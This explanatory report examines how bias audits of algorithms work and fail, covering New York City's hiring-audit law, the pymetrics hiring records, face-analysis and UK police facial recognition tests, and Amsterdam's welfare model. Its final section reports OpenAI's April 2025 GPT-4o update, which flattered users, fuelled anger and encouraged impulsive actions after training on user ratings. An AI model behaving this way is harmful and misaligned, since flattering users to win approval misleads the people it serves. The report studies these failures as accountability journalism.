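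In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found, though it might look at some.

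Enforcement may become tougher. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described "quiet enforcement activity" and reported no penalties. But Sam Levine, who formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has been the department's commissioner since early 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that his strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. The department also has more money and staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, though most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service.

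### Metrics, enforcement or scope?

The law's narrow scope probably explains much of the shortage of audits. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey by Wright and colleagues, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. They had an interest in saying so, but many may have been right, because an employer can avoid the law by giving a tool's score no more weight than an interview. Stricter enforcement would not make such an employer produce an audit. Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result.

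Weak enforcement matters most for employers that are covered by the law and publish nothing. The auditors' accounts of clients who hid their results suggest that such employers exist, but nobody knows how many. The Comptroller's comparison doesn't help, because all 32 companies in it had published an audit. To find out, the department would have to ask employers how they use their tools. Wright and colleagues say the law doesn't let it investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The text of the law doesn't limit the department to acting on complaints.

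The published audits reveal so little because their metrics are flawed, and most of these flaws are fixable. Auditors could calculate ratios at the cut-off scores employers use, report results for applicants of unknown race or sex, and separate each employer's data from the pool. But better metrics alone might have led to fewer published audits. An employer that finds a ratio of 0.7 has to choose between risking a fine and publishing evidence that applicants could use to sue. Even at $1,500 a day, the fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more. If more accurate audits reveal more low ratios, more employers will face this choice.

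Better metrics could therefore do little good until the law's scope and enforcement changed. The federal retreat from disparate-impact liability in 2026 gives employers one less reason to hide low ratios, but private parties can still sue them.

### What the law achieved

Nobody can tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues heard from one employer that had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City. This helps applicants only if the people who now read their applications are less biased than the software was, and the law doesn't require any figures on human reviewers. The researchers think the law is most likely to do good by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them.

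The law also created a market for auditors, and Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 at work. Some of them have become informed critics of the rules. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe problems with the data, the metrics and the choice of groups that their firm found while building software to run the required tests. They published these findings to help other cities and states write better laws.

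The published figures may be the most useful result. About 60 audits disclosed an impact ratio below 0.8, even though their publishers had reasons not to. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate the effect of missing data only because the rules require auditors to state how many people fall into an unknown category. The city added that requirement after public comments on an earlier draft. They have released their dataset and code so that others can repeat the analysis. The 32 companies in the Comptroller's comparison also came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled from public audits.

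Connecticut has since passed a law that draws on New York's and takes effect in October 2027. It requires employers to tell applicants about automated tools and the data those tools use, but it does not require bias audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation. Researchers will therefore have no mandatory audits to check there.

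## Can a hiring tool pass its audit and still discriminate?

New York's audits reveal only what employers and vendors choose to publish, but the hiring-software company pymetrics has let outsiders see far more. In 2020 it paid university researchers to audit how it built its models, and they concluded that it had passed. It later gave another team, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, its records of about 4.2 million job applications. Their paper, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), found adverse impact on Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions they could test. The two findings can both be correct because the auditors checked how pymetrics tested its models, while the later team checked the models' results for real applicants.

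### Building the four-fifths rule into a model

pymetrics scores applicants on how they play short online games, one of which measures their appetite for risk by having them pop balloons. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company built a model for an employer. Typically, 50 to 100 of the employer's best performers in a job played the games. The software learned to tell them apart from a sample of past players, and then scored applicants by how closely their play resembled that of the employees. It did not use race or sex as inputs.

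Such a model can still disadvantage a group whose members tend to play differently. To limit this, pymetrics tested each model on a separate set of past players who had stated their race and sex, usually more than 10,000 people with equal numbers from each group. The software searched for a combination of game features that predicted well with as little bias as possible. A model could be used only if it met the four-fifths rule with the pass mark at the 50th percentile and at the 70th. If no model did, pymetrics could ask the employer to reconsider which employees to use as examples. The company also said it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed.

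### What the 2020 audit covered

Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern University carried out the audit. To protect their independence from the company paying them, they took the money as a grant to the university and received all of it before delivering their findings. They also kept the right to publish unfavourable results, and posted the contract and budget on a web page called *Algorithm Audits*. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the published paper, which states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

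The auditors inspected the code behind seven completed models, along with the data for one of them, and confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly. They also tried to trick the software into producing a biased model by manipulating the employees' data, as a dishonest employer might. Each time, the software either removed the bias or failed to produce a model that it would release. A careless data scientist could have skipped the test, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

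Wilson and colleagues were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to limits they set out in detail. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. They did not assess whether the games predicted who would do a job well. They also warned that the bias test could be wrong if the players in the test set did not resemble the applicants for a particular job. They considered the company's later checks on real applicants a reasonable safeguard against this, but the audit did not cover those checks either.

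Other accounts of the audit make its limits easy to miss. The pymetrics brochure for employers, *Removing Bias from Talent Decisions with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), says that Northeastern audited the company's "platform" for fairness, and that pymetrics complies with the four-fifths rule "to ensure equal employment for all gender and ethnic groups". *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) calls the case an example of "accountable AI done well". That description fits how the auditors worked, but they did not examine how the models treated real applicants.

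### How pooling hides a disparity

Researchers at pymetrics later published their own analysis of real applicants. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it found no difference between groups large enough to prompt scrutiny under US law, but it reported only aggregate results for many positions together. A simple example with two jobs shows what such results can hide:

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
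|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for Black applicants |
| Job B | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 for white applicants |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the pooled ratio is perfect. Black applicants the tool rejects for job A don't benefit from how it treats other Black applicants for job B, which may be at a different company in a different city.

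Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose a tool passes 80% of every group for job C and 20% of every group for job D. If 80 of 100 white applicants apply for job C and the other 20 for job D, and the numbers are reversed for 100 Black applicants, the pooled pass rates are 68% and 32%. The ratio is 0.47, although the tool passes both groups at the same rate for each job. A vendor whose tool is fair therefore also has a reason to report each job separately.

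US guidelines call for assessing adverse impact job by job, although New York's guidance on pooled data appears to call for auditors to merge the records. Pymetrics knew the job-by-job principle, since its own written procedure called for a separate test of each combination of position and location. The audit team's report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), quotes that procedure.

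### Position by position

The records that pymetrics gave to Bommasani and colleagues cover 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They measured significance with

$$z = \frac{s' - s}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n'} + \frac{1}{n}\right)}}$$

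where $s'$ and $s$ are the selection rates of the most-selected group and the group of interest, $n'$ and $n$ are the numbers of applicants in each, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A value of at least 1.96 counts as significant. Job A above has a $z$ of 4.9. With only ten applicants from each group and the same rates, $z$ would be 1.55, and the gap could easily be chance.

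The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Because hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, they also applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5% or less. They found:

| | Pooled selection rate | Pooled ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
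|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

Each pooled ratio in the table is a group's pooled selection rate divided by that of white applicants. The paper also gives an overall ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants, an average of the ratios for separate positions. This is lower than the pooled ratio partly because each position's ratios are measured against its own most-selected group, so even white applicants average only 0.962. Both figures for Black applicants are above 0.8, so neither would reveal the 82 positions.

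In those 82 positions, the model would have had to recommend another 11,513 of the 39,986 Black applications to match the most-selected group's rate, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. Of Black applicants, 31% applied to such positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives this figure as 26%, which is the share of applications.

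The 82 positions make up a tenth of those tested but received a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. This may be partly because a test detects the same gap more easily in a position with many applicants. Without the correction for false alarms, the number of positions rises from 82 to 136. An agency deciding which employers to investigate might reasonably prefer the longer list.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that the real pattern was roughly like a model favouring a group for warehouse jobs and disfavouring it for finance jobs. But complete reversals like job B must have been rare, because only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. More often, the many positions with small gaps or none probably diluted the large gaps in others. Even averages for whole occupations hid most of the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the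 average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although one position in six had adverse impact on them.

The results were worse still for combinations of race and sex. Among applicants who stated both, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. The 2020 audit had excluded these combinations because the auditors and the company did not consider them protected categories under federal rules.

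### Why models that passed could fail later

Nobody has established the cause. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She notes that taking risks looks different to someone at the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal. The models also learn from an employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse.

These explanations are plausible but incomplete, because a proxy for race should also have affected the scores of the past players pymetrics used to test its models. The mismatch that Wilson and colleagues warned about could explain the difference. A model with a ratio of 0.82 on the test set would pass, but its ratio among real applicants could easily be 0.75 if the Black applicants for a particular job differ slightly from the Black players in the test set. The company also used only 555 models for its 1,746 positions, so a model that had passed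 once might screen people for several jobs, each with different applicants.

The small number of models in the audit also mattered. If 10.6% of models had adverse impact on Black applicants, there would be about a 46% chance that none of seven randomly chosen models did. So even if the auditors had tested all seven on real applicants, they would have had a good chance of finding no such impact.

The company's checks after release should have caught many of these positions. The published figures don't show whether pymetrics ran those checks in every case, or how long it kept using a model that failed one. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

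### Rejected everywhere

The records also allowed the researchers to follow the same person from one employer to another, which no audit of a single employer can do. pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who applied to several of its clients within that period was judged on the same performance each time. In some cases, two employers used the same model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the other.

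Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when the software recommends a person for none of the positions they apply to. Some of this would happen by bad luck even if every decision were independent. If position $j$ recommends a share $s_j$ of its applicants, the chance that $k$ independent decisions all go against someone is

$$(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k)$$

If three positions have independent rejection rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, someone who applies to all three has a 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%, chance of being rejected every time. The researchers compared actual outcomes with this baseline.

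Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants and the decisions were independent, that figure would be about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, compared with 0.02% by the same rough calculation. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers almost 36,000 people. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 21 people.

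To find out whether those people could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, and obtained results for 939. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. Since few people would apply for every kind of job, the researchers then limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually faced. An applicant would need 25 applications to reduce the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. Even a recommendation only makes it likely that a recruiter will look at the application.

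These results show that the decisions were correlated, but not that sharing a vendor caused all of the correlation. Suppose half of all applicants are weak, and independent recruiters reject weak applicants 80% of the time and the others 20% of the time. The average rejection rate is 50%, so the baseline for being rejected all four times is 6%. But 21% of applicants would be rejected all four times, even though the recruiters share no software.

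The researchers compared their results with hiring that did not depend on a single vendor. In an earlier experiment, economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and the rate of systemic rejection closely matched the baseline. But the economists had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the difference between strong and weak applicants, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the shared vendor than it first appears.

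The correlation can do harm whatever its cause. If pymetrics' games produce a wrong assessment of an applicant, every client may receive it for most of a year, and recruiters who would have disagreed may never see the application.

The job seekers suing Workday have a similar complaint. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that Derek Mobley, who is Black, filed the case in 2023 after companies using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 positions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. As of June 2026, the judge was considering whether Workday could also be liable under California law, and no court had found that its tools discriminate. Determining whether they do would require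 the selection rates for those positions, not just a count of rejections, and ideally information on how qualified the applicants were.

### What the records leave open

The study by Bommasani and colleagues doesn't prove that any employer broke the law. They had no independent measure of how well applicants could do the jobs, or of how well the models predicted job performance, so nobody can tell whether an employer could justify a disparity. US law also may not cover some of the positions, since many applicants lived abroad and the most common city in the data was London.

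Race is unknown for 60% of applicants, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers expect their totals to be too low because they could not count affected people who did not state their race and had to leave out many positions. For a single position, though, including the applicants whose race is unknown could raise or lower the ratio, as in New York's audits.

The data also record recommendations, not hires. Each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, so recruiters probably ignored most of the people the software did not recommend. But some employers used finer categories than yes or no, and all could add their own judgement. The results come from one vendor's games between 2018 and 2022, and may not apply to tools that use language models to read résumés.

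Abandoning the software would not necessarily help Black applicants. pymetrics says in its brochure that résumé reviews select 74 applicants of colour for every 100 white applicants, and that cognitive tests select 32. These are a vendor's figures for its competitors, and averages can hide differences between jobs. But human recruiters clearly discriminate too. In the experiment with fictitious applications, the economists found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That figure is not directly comparable with the 10.6% for pymetrics, because the economists compared similar résumés, while the pymetrics applicants may have differed in ability.

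### Who had the data

Both harms in the pymetrics records could be measured, but had not been. The researchers found the adverse impact with a rule from 1978, and calculating the baseline for systemic rejection takes only multiplication. pymetrics had the records and could have done both calculations at any time. An employer could have tested its own positions, but could not have seen what happened to its applicants elsewhere.

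Bommasani, another of the researchers, advises vendors to measure adverse impact separately for each model and product, and employers to ask for the results before they buy. Bana suggests that employers let a random sample of applicants through the first stage whatever their scores, and see how they do. This would provide evidence, missing from the pymetrics records, about whether the people the software rejects could do the job.

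Testing each position separately makes the samples smaller, and some are too small to test. Even with all of the company's records, the researchers could not test 974 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. An auditor could combine similar jobs at the same employer to get a larger sample, but that could hide differences between them. Readers could see both problems in a report that gives the pooled ratio, the ratio for each position large enough to test, and the number of positions too small to test.

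Outside researchers depend on the vendor's cooperation. Under its agreement with the research team, pymetrics could remove confidential information from the paper but could not block unfavourable findings. The agreement also barred the researchers from sharing the data and required them to delete it when their access ended, so anyone who wants to check the results must ask the company for access. The researchers worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share records. They recommend that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.

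## When have numbers exposed harm, and when have they missed it?

The disparities in pymetrics' records became public only after people outside the company calculated them. Measurement has also exposed harm beyond hiring, first in commercial face analysis in 2018 and later in British police software. But the developers' own tests of a welfare model in Amsterdam and a 2025 update to ChatGPT gave good results shortly before both systems went wrong in use.

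### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In the 2010s, several companies sold software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined two benchmarks for face analysis and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. They assembled a set of photographs balanced by gender and skin type and tested three commercial products on it. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

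An unbalanced benchmark can hide a gap of this size. Suppose a product misclassifies 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of everyone else. If darker-skinned women make up 7% of a benchmark, the overall error rate is 3.2%, and the vendor can truthfully advertise an accuracy of about 97%. If they make up a quarter of it, the same product's error rate is 9.3%.

The researchers named the vendors, and *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the products again. It found that IBM, Microsoft and Face++ had all released updates within seven months of the first audit, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

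The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that the publicity worked. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos on the same photographs earlier, so their products might have been improving too. The speed of the three updates shows that the errors were fixable. But the updates could not address the objection of people who don't want software to guess their gender at all.

### A test of police facial recognition

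British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, using software from Cognitec. In December 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory's independent test of the software.

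The laboratory compared photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets against a database of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. In some searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, which the software was supposed to return. In the others it did not, so anyone the software returned was a false match.

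The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and can return only those above a threshold. The table shows how often it found the right person, and how often a search for someone who was not in the database produced a false match:

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
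| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, and the results were almost identical for every group. A vendor who reported only this result would have scored nearly perfectly on both accuracy and fairness. The disparity appears only in searches for people who are not in the database.

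Which threshold looks fairest also depends on whether one compares the ratio of false-match rates or the difference between them. At 0.70, a search for a Black person is about four times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a white person. At 0.80, it is more than 100 times as likely, although this ratio is very imprecise because so few white volunteers had false matches. But the difference between the two rates shrinks from 39 percentage points to 5.5. An auditor who looked only at ratios would prefer the lower threshold, at which every group gets far more false matches.

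A false match may harm the person whose custody photograph the software returns, rather than the person in the suspect's photograph, because police may then treat the person returned as a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the one in the suspect's photograph. The laboratory therefore estimated who would be the top false match if the suspects had the same mix of groups as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of these false matches, against about 1% of the arrests used in the estimate. Asian men would make up 27%, against 7% of arrests, and white men 29%, against 69%. These figures assume a database with equal numbers from each group, which the real one is unlikely to have.

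### What the police did with the result

The government knew about the bias before it published the test. *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones (2026), dates the laboratory's first findings to March 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the order, because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

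At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from about 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. It is not clear how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 would have lost only about 8% of the true matches. Either most of the results that disappeared were false matches, or the pictures police use are much worse than the test photographs, so even true matches get low scores. The second explanation is plausible, because the photographers in the test retook blurred pictures. To find out, police would have to check a sample of the lost leads and count how many were correct.

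The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test gives a success rate of over 99% at the police's setting. In the laboratory's table, the software reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, where the differences between groups are large. The summary also describes the bias as occurring in "a limited set of circumstances".

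The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only days before publication. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

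The Home Office replied that trained staff and an investigating officer check every possible match, and that officers must find other evidence before acting. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match. The laboratory did not test officers' checks, so its figures are not evidence for or against the Home Office's defence.

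Police inspectors examined those checks in 2026 and found problems that an error rate for the software would not show. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some did too little to confirm matches before acting on them. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Staff also searched with blurred pictures and pictures of several faces.

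The long-term remedy is better software. Between 2018 and 2024, the false match rate of Cognitec's software for the worst-affected group in one series of tests fell from 1.9% to 0.5%, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office chose to replace Cognitec's software with that of another company, Idemia, which police forces can start using in 2027.

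The government's claims for the replacement software have grown stronger. In December 2025, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test reported that, at some settings, the software showed "no significant demographic variation in performance". By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias".

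The first statement is much weaker than the second because it covers only some settings, and a real difference can fall short of statistical significance. In the Cognitec test, the false match rate at a threshold of 0.85 was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, but the laboratory considered the differences at that threshold too small to assess as statistically significant. The laboratory's definition counts a system as equitable when the differences are not statistically significant, so a system can qualify more easily in a small test. The laboratory acknowledges that fewer volunteers would have reduced the test's power to find differences. A certifier could avoid this problem by stating the largest difference that the data cannot rule out.

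### Equal error rates and acceptable surveillance

Even if facial recognition software made no errors, there would still be the question of when police should use it. In 2026 London's Metropolitan Police announced that they would use live facial recognition, which scans passers-by for wanted people, to police a protest for the first time. The cameras were to cover an area of Camden that protesters were likely to use, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. Someone who stays away from a protest to avoid having their face scanned by police isn't objecting to the software's errors, and a system that recognised everyone correctly might deter them more.

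*Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* (2026), a response from the PROBabLE Futures research project at Northumbria University, argues that a commitment to independent regulation means accepting that some uses are disproportionate and so will not be permitted. Supporters can point to benefits in Croydon, where cameras at a fixed site led to 173 arrests in about six months, including of people wanted for rape and kidnap. A legislator could reasonably decide that these arrests justify the cameras in Croydon but not at a protest. Error rates matter to both decisions, but they would be much the same in both places.

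Whether police use of facial recognition discriminates also depends on whom officers choose to scan. South Wales Police officers can photograph someone with a phone and check the face against a database using NeoFace, which is not a Cognitec product. The force cited an earlier National Physical Laboratory study of NeoFace to justify restarting its use of facial recognition. It said the study confirmed that "the way South Wales Police uses the technology does not discriminate", ID Tech reported.

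In 2025 its officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children in this way. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, compared with 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the figures through a freedom-of-information request, and the force is reviewing its approach. With only 271 people, the percentage is imprecise, and the comparison with arrests does not show why officers chose each person. But it is easy to count whom officers choose to scan, and a test of the software's errors does not measure this.

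The National Physical Laboratory found that, with Cognitec's software, the mix of people whose photographs police submit can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias. The government's plans for new legislation, announced in November 2026, treat bias and proportionality separately. Police technology would need independent testing for bias, and a specific law would require facial recognition to be proportionate. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules.

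A measured risk is sometimes enough to make police stop using a system. Essex Police paused live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). But the police chiefs who abandoned the higher threshold also had measurements, so figures alone do not ensure that police will stop.

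### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to make a model fair before using it. The Netherlands had recently had a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can check bank statements and visit homes unannounced, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of cases, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, carried by the Pulitzer Center.

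The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Officials knew that some of the remaining characteristics could stand in for nationality, so they tested for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following results for the first version:

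| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a sensible aim, but equality on this measure can still leave innocent people in one group at greater risk of being wrongly flagged. The table implies that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, the risk for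 those who needed no investigation would have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants.

To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among past applicants who had needed an investigation, the city gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. Among those who had not needed one, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and faulty applications, so characteristics that stood in for nationality became less useful for the prediction.

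The reweighting worked by the city's chosen measure. The first version had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and the new version wrongly flagged both groups at almost the same rate. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse found that the gap in the fourth measure had grown. It also found that full-time parents were already wrongly flagged more than other applicants and that the new version widened this gap, a bias the city had not tested for.

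Lighthouse calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong, because the incompatibility theorems do not imply that every improvement on one measure worsens another.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

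Flags probably increased because the model's threshold was too low. More than half of the applications in the training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse could not explain why the bias reversed.

The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse points out that the model replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

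The two accounts of the bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The $z$ value would be about 1.8, just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. So the pilot's figures could have shown a bias against women even though the city couldn't tell whether it would last.

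In late November 2023, the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The model's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025. It marks the model as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than caseworkers on almost all sensitive characteristics.

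Stopping the model did not end the discrimination. While developing it, the city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, and it has now gone back to relying on them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that this was "a bit like no decision", according to the Pulitzer Center. The objection is fair. Without the bias tests, the city might never have learned about its caseworkers' errors, and it could use the same measurements to improve their work.

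The people the model would have scored objected to more than bias. In March 2022, two months before the first version's bias results, the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, asked the city to abandon the experiment. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it objected to the lack of democratic control. It also warned about bias, and the city removed age and some other characteristics in response. But the city continued the experiment and treated the other objections as something to manage, and the council stopped taking part.

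Better results in the pilot would have answered the council's concern about bias, but not its objection to the city profiling applicants in this way. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Comparing error rates between groups would not have raised that possibility, because such tests assess a model only for the purpose it already has.

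### A ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

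OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran on the new version before release. Standard tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though some covered subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version, and recorded their ratings, which answers they preferred and how they used the service.

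Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk with each model before release, had said that the update "felt" slightly off. They had not specifically identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their vague unease and the good figures, and it released the update.

The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault, because people tend to like being agreed with, so a more flattering model can get better ratings. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the model more agreeable. It then used the same kind of ratings to help decide whether the result was good, so the trial was not an independent check on the reward. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT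 changes over time.

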